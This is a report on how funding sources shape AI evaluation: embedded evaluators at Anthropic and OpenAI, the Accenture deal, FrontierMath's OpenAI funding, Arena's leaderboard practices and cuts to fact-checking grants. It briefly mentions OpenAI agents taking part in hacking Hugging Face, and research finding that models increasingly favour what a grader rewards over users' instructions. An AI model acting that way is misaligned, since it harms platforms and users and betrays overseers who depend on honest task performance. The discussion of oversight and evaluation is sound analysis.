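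Donors with AI shares may therefore have more influence over which topics evaluators study than over particular findings. A donor who made a fortune from AI may sincerely worry about models escaping human control but be less interested in, for example, their effect on wages. Evaluators would then study loss of control more carefully than wages, even if no donor told them to.

### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

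Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to follow the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated, METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic.

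METR deserves credit for disclosing friendships, but disclosure does not make it easier for people to criticise their friends. Stricter rules would make it harder to find qualified evaluators, because few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models and many of them learned by working at AI companies. METR could still exclude people from assessments in which they have close personal ties, as Transluce does with financial ties.

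METR's new funding should help with staffing. Its website lists 27 technical staff besides its leaders, and they also have to cover other companies and do their own research.

The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR itself warned people not to expect too much of its work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, described its work on them as informal pilots, and said it had not meant to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

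METR now has much better access, but it still cannot make Anthropic act on what it finds. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or disprove in public. A company would find it harder to ignore a failed claim than a general concern.

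### Is there evidence of bias?

METR has published findings that the companies it evaluates probably disliked. In May 2026, it reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

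In August METR published a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The subject was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the hack was already public, so the report is a weaker test of METR's independence than one revealing an unknown problem would be.

The November findings are a better test. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the private version, calculated from one leading indicator that the factor was 1.97, according to Brinsa. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published separately the same day, agreed that the catastrophic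 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing either criticism, although it was about to sell shares to the public.

The company also did not punish METR for the May review, and five months later it gave METR more access. This is only one case, and a company that wants credit for openness has a reason to tolerate some criticism. A more severe finding, such as a recommendation to withdraw a profitable model, would be a harder test of the relationship.

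A few critical reports cannot rule out bias, because nobody knows what METR would have written if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation. Comparing drafts from before and after a company has seen them is one way to find out. METR allowed this comparison in May by publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers of the Opus 5.5 summary have only the final text, which Anthropic had been able to edit.

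Researchers could also ask several evaluators to assess the same model from the same evidence, and see whether those with more to lose from a harsh report gave milder assessments. This would resemble the comparison of S&P and Moody's in the 1970s. If the evidence differed, the results would be hard to interpret, because an embedded evaluator might be more reassuring only because it had seen reassuring evidence that the others hadn't. A pattern of evaluators losing access after harsh reports would also suggest bias, but outsiders could spot it only if companies and evaluators announced when and why an arrangement ended.

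No published study appears to have made these comparisons, and there is no public case of METR or Transluce changing a conclusion to please a donor or developer. The closest thing to direct evidence is METR's admission that it left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report, where the pressure came from its need for access.

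## AI evaluators paid by the developer: Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that helps companies and governments adopt new technology, to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. METR also evaluates models inside Anthropic but takes no fee.

### What the companies announced

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. As embedded evaluators, they should also be able to watch a model in training, follow the decisions about it, and question Anthropic's employees.

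Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI evaluation. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the money as committed, but Anthropic's own wording is less firm. Anthropic's $1 billion is an investment, not a fee. It may cover hiring, training and computing, and how much of it Accenture will receive does not appear to be public.

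Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. This does not explain why Anthropic chose a business partner as its evaluator.

### The other business between them

In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice dedicated to Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its coding tool, Claude Code, in what was then Anthropic's largest deployment. The companies also agreed to develop products together for banks, healthcare and public agencies, and to invest jointly in a centre for designing them. Accenture now markets Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform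 that the two companies launched together.

Accenture buys Claude, sells services based on it and helps to develop new products with it. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it could lose sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well, because companies considering Claude would read the report. The Indian rating agencies that favoured their consulting clients did not have this additional conflict of interest, because they did not sell those clients' products.

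Accenture has some protection against depending on Anthropic. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's billion went to it in fees, they would make up only about 0.3 per cent of its income. It also works with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. TechInformed noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic. A consulting firm that recommends Claude to a bank also has its own reasons to want to know what could go wrong.

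The evaluators work for Faculty, a much smaller Accenture subsidiary that may need the contract more than Accenture does. Accenture's clients would notice if Claude leaked customer records, but they have no way of knowing whether Accenture overlooked a problem in the training of an unreleased model.

Anthropic clearly has two of the four powers of a payer, since it chose the evaluator and grants the access. The contract does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how the companies set the fee, when Anthropic may end the work, or whether Accenture needs permission to publish.

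### Comparing the deal with the open letter

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Transluce. The letter responds to a series of promises by AI companies and does not mention Accenture, but its conditions can be used as a checklist to assess the deal.

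| Condition in the letter | Accenture's position at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| No ownership or governance by a frontier AI company | No sign that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture |
| No other significant commercial business | Joint business group, joint products and a large Claude deployment |
| No payment that depends on findings | Terms not public |
| Full editorial control for the evaluator | Terms not public |
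| Several evaluators with different expertise | Anthropic also works with METR and others |
| Access like a highly privileged employee's | Access "comparable to an employee's", details not public |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Terms not public |

On any ordinary reading, Anthropic's deal with Accenture does not meet the condition on other business. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding its shares does not cover a firm that earns money by selling Claude.

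The leniency inequality shows why other business matters even if the evaluation fee is fixed. Suppose the evaluation contract is worth 100 million dollars in future profit, and a harsh report carries a 5 per cent risk of losing it. Suppose also that a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator 300 million. The expected cost is then 5 million for honesty and 15 million for leniency, so honesty is more profitable. If the evaluator would also lose 500 million in other business along with the contract, the expected cost of honesty rises to 30 million, and leniency becomes more profitable.

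These figures are invented, and they leave out what Anthropic would lose. Accenture brings it customers, so dropping Accenture over an unfavourable report would be expensive. If that cut Accenture's risk of losing Anthropic's business to below 2.5 per cent, Accenture would again make more money by reporting honestly.

Some of the signatories lead organisations that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in a rule that would exclude Accenture. But American securities regulations contain a similar rule, which generally bars auditors from direct business relationships with the companies they audit, except to supply professional services or buy the companies' products as ordinary customers. Under that standard, Accenture might be allowed to use Claude, but the joint products would be hard to justify.

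### OpenAI's paid and unpaid assessors

OpenAI has disclosed more about how it deals with outside evaluators. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

Contract excerpts suggest that control over publication may matter more than the fee. One excerpt counts the evaluator's own work as OpenAI's confidential information and requires the evaluator to get written approval before publishing. The contract terms are also confidential, so the evaluator would apparently need permission to disclose what it earned. A less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results from models that are already public, and most of its secrecy obligations end after two years.

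OpenAI said it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer can use this kind of review to catch real mistakes, but it can also contest findings it dislikes, and the public sees only the version the developer approved.

The terms improved somewhat when OpenAI brought evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*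 (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal.

Transluce turned down payment for its six-week pilot with OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

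Goodfire's position is less clear. It will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work", but he infers this rather than citing a disclosed payment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of another offer could tempt Goodfire more than any evaluation fee, though its refusal may mean that it values its independence.

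Critics of the programme have complained mostly about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers doubted that Apollo could reach a definite conclusion from that.

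### Why developers commission outside assessments

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors. The first is to confirm a developer's own work, for example by repeating a test in which a model fell just short of a dangerous level of ability, or by checking whether a test about biological weapons measures more than general knowledge of microbiology. The second is to examine a safety claim by different methods, such as attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. The third is to provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

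Paying an evaluator raises few concerns when a developer needs an extra virologist to help design a test, but it is more of a problem when the developer wants an outsider to tell the public that a model is safe. If one contract covers both, the evaluator may vouch for safeguards it helped to improve. American regulators forbid rating agencies from rating products they helped to design for the same reason. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators both to find its blind spots and to verify that it keeps its commitments, so its contracts would need to separate these roles.

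Developers also influence what gets examined by deciding when to call in an assessor and what to ask. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development.

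OpenAI has since published four areas that it wants assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often allow such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay also gives the developer time to prepare its response and makes the public wait longer for bad news.

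Developers can influence coverage even earlier by paying for tests to be built. The Stack described an earlier Anthropic scheme to fund outsiders who wanted to build evaluations. Successful applicants would run a pilot for a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the result. The builders could also distribute or sell their tests elsewhere, which might benefit other developers and governments, but Anthropic decided which ideas got through the pilot.

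### The case for letting developers pay

The best argument for the Accenture deal is its scale. The billion Anthropic plans to spend over five years is about 14 times what METR raised in six months of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Monitoring models throughout training takes far more people than testing a finished one, and a large consulting firm can recruit them faster than most charities.

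Anthropic can also start paying now, while a pooled fund would first need rules, contributors and somebody to run it. Any evaluators that Accenture trains in the meantime could later work for such a fund. It is also fair for a company that creates a risk to pay for checking it, as Gujarat's factories do, instead of leaving that to donors or taxpayers.

Payment does not seem necessary for access, since METR got access inside Anthropic without being paid. The need for a large workforce does not fully justify choosing Accenture either. Most big consulting firms have dealings with AI developers, but Anthropic could have looked for one with a smaller stake in selling Claude, or asked an outside body to choose the firm.

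The new money could also limit who evaluates AI models and which dangers they look for, though nobody has shown that either is happening. If Accenture hires many of the few people who know how to evaluate advanced models, nonprofits and governments may struggle to find staff. Accenture's experience with business customers may also lead evaluators to give more attention to failures in offices and less to dangers that appear only inside an AI laboratory.

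### Findings from paid evaluators so far

By early December 2026, less than three months after the announcement, Accenture did not appear to have published any findings from its work inside Anthropic. This is not evidence of bias, because a serious assessment could easily take longer.

OpenAI's longer record shows that evaluators it works with can publish unwelcome results. Apollo and OpenAI found in joint research that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, outside reviewers criticised how it estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its method, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

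Neither case shows how payment affects evaluations, because OpenAI does not say whether these evaluators accepted any. In its 2025 account, OpenAI also links to reports by METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular without saying which of them it paid. METR's rules exclude payment, but readers cannot tell which of the others were paid, so outsiders cannot check whether paid reports are milder.

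Anthropic now has a paid evaluator, Accenture, and an unpaid one, METR. If it gave both the same evidence, readers could compare their reports. One pair of reports could not separate the effect of payment from differences in skill, but a series of pairs might.

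## Benchmarks and leaderboards funded by the companies they score

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they launch a model, and customers, investors and journalists use them to judge who is ahead. Good benchmarks are expensive because somebody has to write questions that are hard, new and correctly marked. Some of the money comes from the developers whose models are scored.

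### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Secrecy mattered because a model trained on the problems could repeat remembered answers. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors probably believed that Epoch would keep the problems and solutions entirely private.

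OpenAI was paying for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark, and could see most of it. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath. That day, a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after a LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement.

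Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that "we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, and had told others nothing. Epoch later acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why it told many contributors nothing.

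OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any developer's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. For 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions.

Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI by then had access to all 290 unpublished problems in the original set and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20.

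### Did OpenAI's access inflate its scores?

When OpenAI announced the o3 result, Epoch could not check it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it because Epoch was still developing the held-out problems. Besiroglu's reply had described those problems as if they already existed. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath.

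In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI may also have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems to get its higher headline score. The gap between that score and Epoch's is a reason to distrust headline scores that developers measure themselves, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

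The held-out problems allow a better test, because a model that had memorised solutions should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the held-out problems in Tier 4 and 25 per cent of the others. But in the original set it solved 42 per cent of the held-out problems and 52 per cent of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

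These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely, but they cannot exclude a smaller advantage. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would hide some of the benefit of having seen the others. The original set had only 53 problems with held-out solutions, so the true score on them could be anywhere from about 5 points higher to 25 points lower than on the rest. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 and could have hired mathematicians to solve them. Comparing other developers' models on the same two groups would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of access. None of these tests used o3, the model that the dispute was originally about.

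### An advantage without cheating

A developer with access to a benchmark can benefit even without training on it. It can test many experimental models during development and keep the changes that raise the score, while its rivals must wait for Epoch to test a finished model. Several commenters on the LessWrong post thought this mattered more than memorised answers. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders cannot check this.

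Access to the solutions is also useful because some were wrong, and a developer that can read them may be able to tell whether the error was in its model's answer or in the answer key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the second version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore do not seem to have favoured OpenAI much, though they probably distorted the published scores more than anything OpenAI is known to have done.

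The secrecy did harm that held-out problems cannot repair, even if every score was honest. Some mathematicians might have refused to help OpenAI build a better model, and Epoch took that choice from them. One commenter said that neither the money nor OpenAI's access was a problem, but that concealing them would make people trust Epoch less in future.

Epoch now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish both. It has also published an unflattering result for a paying client. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4, which scored 2 per cent on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses the payment and adds that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong rather than giving xAI the benefit of the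 doubt.

### Who funds Epoch now

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors, and most of the donated money comes from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. Coefficient's listed gifts since 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, or roughly 96 per cent of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. *Funders* does not list donors of less than $70,000.

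Epoch also lists its paid work for companies, but not the amounts. In 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind paid for an evaluation of its own mathematics system. Readers can therefore see which companies are clients but not how much income Epoch would lose if one left. Epoch requires editorial independence over work it can publish. It invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains financially when the industry does well.

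Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids part of the earlier trouble because its problems are unsolved, so there are no solutions to leak. Epoch owns the benchmark and sells access to the programs that check answers. Anyone can buy access, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can still check its own attempts as often as it likes.

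### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses votes instead of an answer key to compare models. A visitor to its website types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. The software finds the set of scores that best explains all the votes together. If two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first beats the second, leaving ties aside, is

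1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of contests, and a lead of 20 points about 53 per cent. Two models that have not been matched directly can still be compared through opponents they share.

### Publishing the best of several scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring large developers. They combined records of about 2 million contests involving 243 models and found that some developers could test several versions of a model under code names and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 such versions on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

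Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They began asking questions after noticing that Arena showed one of their models less often than its rivals, and they disclose this in the paper.

Publishing the best of several scores raises the expected result even when the versions are identical. Suppose that every score is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With one version, the errors average zero. With two, the better score is too high unless both come out low, so it is too high three times in four. The average error is now

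0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points

With five versions, the best score is too high 31 times in 32 and its average error is 9.4 points, even though the model has not improved.

Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest score among 10 identical copies would be about 17 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 copies would be about 22 points too high.

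Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, so some of the gain from choosing among them would reflect real differences in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. A reader who sees only the highest score cannot tell how much of it is luck. The practice resembles rating shopping, in which a bond issuer shows one product to several raters, except that the developer shows many products to a single rater.

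Large developers also got more of Arena's data. When a developer runs its own model for Arena, it can collect every question users send the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of contests, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

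To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on data containing different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70 per cent raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. A developer with plenty of Arena data could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much better at anything else.

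### Arena's reply

Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, any developer could submit as many versions as its systems had room for, and large companies tested more models because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

Arena also disputed the size of the effect. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assume. In Arena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks towards zero as more people vote.

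Arena is right that the bonus fades. If a version is chosen for its lucky early votes, its later votes should be no luckier than average, so about half the bonus remains once the early votes are half the total. But a score gets the most attention at launch, and 11 points can move a model up a few places among close competitors. Arena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but this means that a developer that can pick the higher score gains by luck.

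Other disagreements were mostly about definitions. Arena said that open models made up 40.9 per cent of its contests, not 8.8 per cent as the critics claimed. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's. Arena's objection to the training experiment is stronger, because the experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, which has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model to judge the answers. The experiment shows that the data helps on a similar test, not that it would double a model's win rate with human voters.

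Arena announced plans to state clearly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A developer testing exactly ten would avoid the label, even though ten identical copies are enough to gain 17 points in the example above. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three, but Arena's plans included neither change.

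### From university project to company

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office.

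In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Its customers get results based on users' votes, along with samples of the underlying data, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations.

Arena's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) passed $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

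Arena now earns money from companies it ranks, while voters and most readers of the rankings pay nothing. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* infers from Arena's rapid growth that its early income came from a few large contracts. If so, the future income from one client, V in the leniency inequality, could be very large.

Arena has less room to be lenient than a rating agency, because strangers cast the votes without knowing which model wrote which answer. But Arena decides how often each model appears, how many versions a developer may test and who gets the data. It could use any of these decisions to help a good customer without changing any votes.

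No public evidence shows that paying Arena has improved a model's rank. Singh and colleagues studied records that end in April 2025, before Arena had anything to sell. The unequal treatment they describe therefore cannot have been a reward for buying its evaluations. Large developers had other things to offer, including popular models that brought visitors to the site. Repeating the study with data from after September 2025 would show whether paying customers now get more tests or more contests than similar developers that don't pay.

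Arena's business model is spreading. Design Arena, a smaller leaderboard with about ten employees, is free to the public and gets most of its revenue from businesses, especially AI developers. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, the developers buy private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results timed for a model's launch day.

### What paid benchmarks leave out

Developers and their customers pay to measure abilities they can sell. Arena's paid evaluations concentrate on software engineering, law, medicine and scientific research. FrontierMath covers mathematics, where developers compete for prestige and a computer can mark the answers. The need for automatic marking also affects which areas of mathematics are covered. Epoch acknowledges that its Open Problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory and leave out many important questions whose answers a program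 cannot check.

Languages may get uneven coverage on Arena even if nobody intends it. A model's score in a language depends on votes from people who use that language, so if few visitors use it, the score rests on few votes and has a wide margin of error. There seem to be no public figures on how developers divide their evaluation spending between languages.

Benchmarks may not measure what users need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, evaluators, funders and users. Its benchmarks give too much weight to reasoning and coding relative to users' needs, and too little to communication at first and to safety later. The researchers set those weights by hand, partly from the benchmarks of 2023, so the mismatch is an assumption, not a measurement of the real market. The simulation is more useful for showing the mismatch's effects.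 Keeping test questions secret makes a benchmark harder to game but can't make it measure what users need. In the simulation, secrecy brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few.

Safety benchmarks are harder to sell because a bad result could embarrass the buyer. Arena did release an Alignment Index with its October funding, which is meant to measure how AI departs from human values in everyday use. Donors pay for some of the work that has few commercial buyers. Sentinel Bio, for example, gave Epoch $165,000 over two years to track AI models used in biology. But most outside evaluations depend on a few funders, so some risks may still get little attention.

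*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) explains why private funding is likely to fall short even for popular subjects. The free-rider problem applies here too. Everyone who relies on the scores benefits from better questions, but the company that makes the benchmark collects only part of that value, so it spends too little on writing them. The shortfall grows as models improve, because easy questions stop separating good models from better ones and only scarce experts can write the replacements.

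Esposito and Zhang's evidence that such experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour and benefits if buyers believe it is scarce. The argument about incentives does not depend on that data. FrontierMath's errors are consistent with the argument, since a correct answer key helps every developer and reader but only one organisation pays to check it. Esposito and Zhang recommend sustained public or quasi-public funding, with independent governance and a stock of questions that no developer can see.

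## Government money: grants to fact-checkers and state AI institutes

Esposito and Zhang recommend public money for benchmarks, and governments already pay for other kinds of checking. For decades the United States has given grants to news organisations abroad, some of which check facts. The United States and Britain have also run state institutes for testing AI models since soon after the first AI safety summit in 2023. This money doesn't come from the companies or politicians being checked, but it depends on whoever is in office.

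### The aid freeze of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to foreign aid while his administration reviewed it. The order effectively shut down the work of USAID, the main American aid agency, and ended a policy of supporting independent journalism around the world. *Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, by Sabet and Abbott, traces that policy to the aftermath of the Second World War. *USAID funding freeze has disrupted the already reeling journalism world* (Shetty, 2025) reported that some journalists lost their funding mid-project.

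American money also reached newsrooms through the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that Congress helped to set up in 1983 and still funds. NED gave media outlets $51 million in 2022, according to ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025). NED said that the vast majority of its funding did not count as foreign assistance, but it still could not access its accounts at the Treasury, NPR reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025). That money sustained "nearly all of its grantmaking and operations", NED said in a statement quoted in *National Endowment for Democracy Confirms Its Funding Has Been Suspended* (2025).

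NED went to court in March, and in August a federal judge ordered the government to release money it had withheld. Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) notes that NED secured its funding for that year but that its later grants may be at risk. Although Congress had approved the money and NED had a good legal case, its grantees went unpaid during the court case.

### What stopped

The clearest example of a fact-checker affected by the cuts is in Mongolia. Dulamkhorloo Baatar founded the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which got most of its income from Meta, and leads the Nest Center, a journalism organisation that USAID supported. Francisco (2026) reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* that Baatar lost money from both funders. To keep the fact-checking outlet running, she began working with government bodies and private companies, including a project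 with the police on online scams. Baatar says the outlet protects its editorial independence, but losing US government money may have made it more dependent on the Mongolian government, and it may now find it harder to check claims by the police.

The freeze also affected journalism more broadly. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an investigative outlet that also funds other newsrooms, had to make major cuts after the freeze hit 29 per cent of its operating budget for 2025. The head of an outlet covering Syria told Nieman Reports' *Lights Out* that USAID was ending most of its projects, and that the outlet might have to stop reporting on the country's most pressing problems. The International Republican Institute, an American democracy group, had 95 programmes in Latin American countries such as Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua, and 14ymedio's *Only Four Venezuelan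 Entities, and No Cuban, Survive Trump's Cuts* (2025) reports that four survived.

No public record appears to list the fact-checks that stopped. The narrower coverage in the IFCN's survey for 2025 could be due to the aid cuts or the loss of Meta's money. Angie Drobnic Holan, the network's director, said only that USAID's sudden end had "a big effect on fact-checkers".

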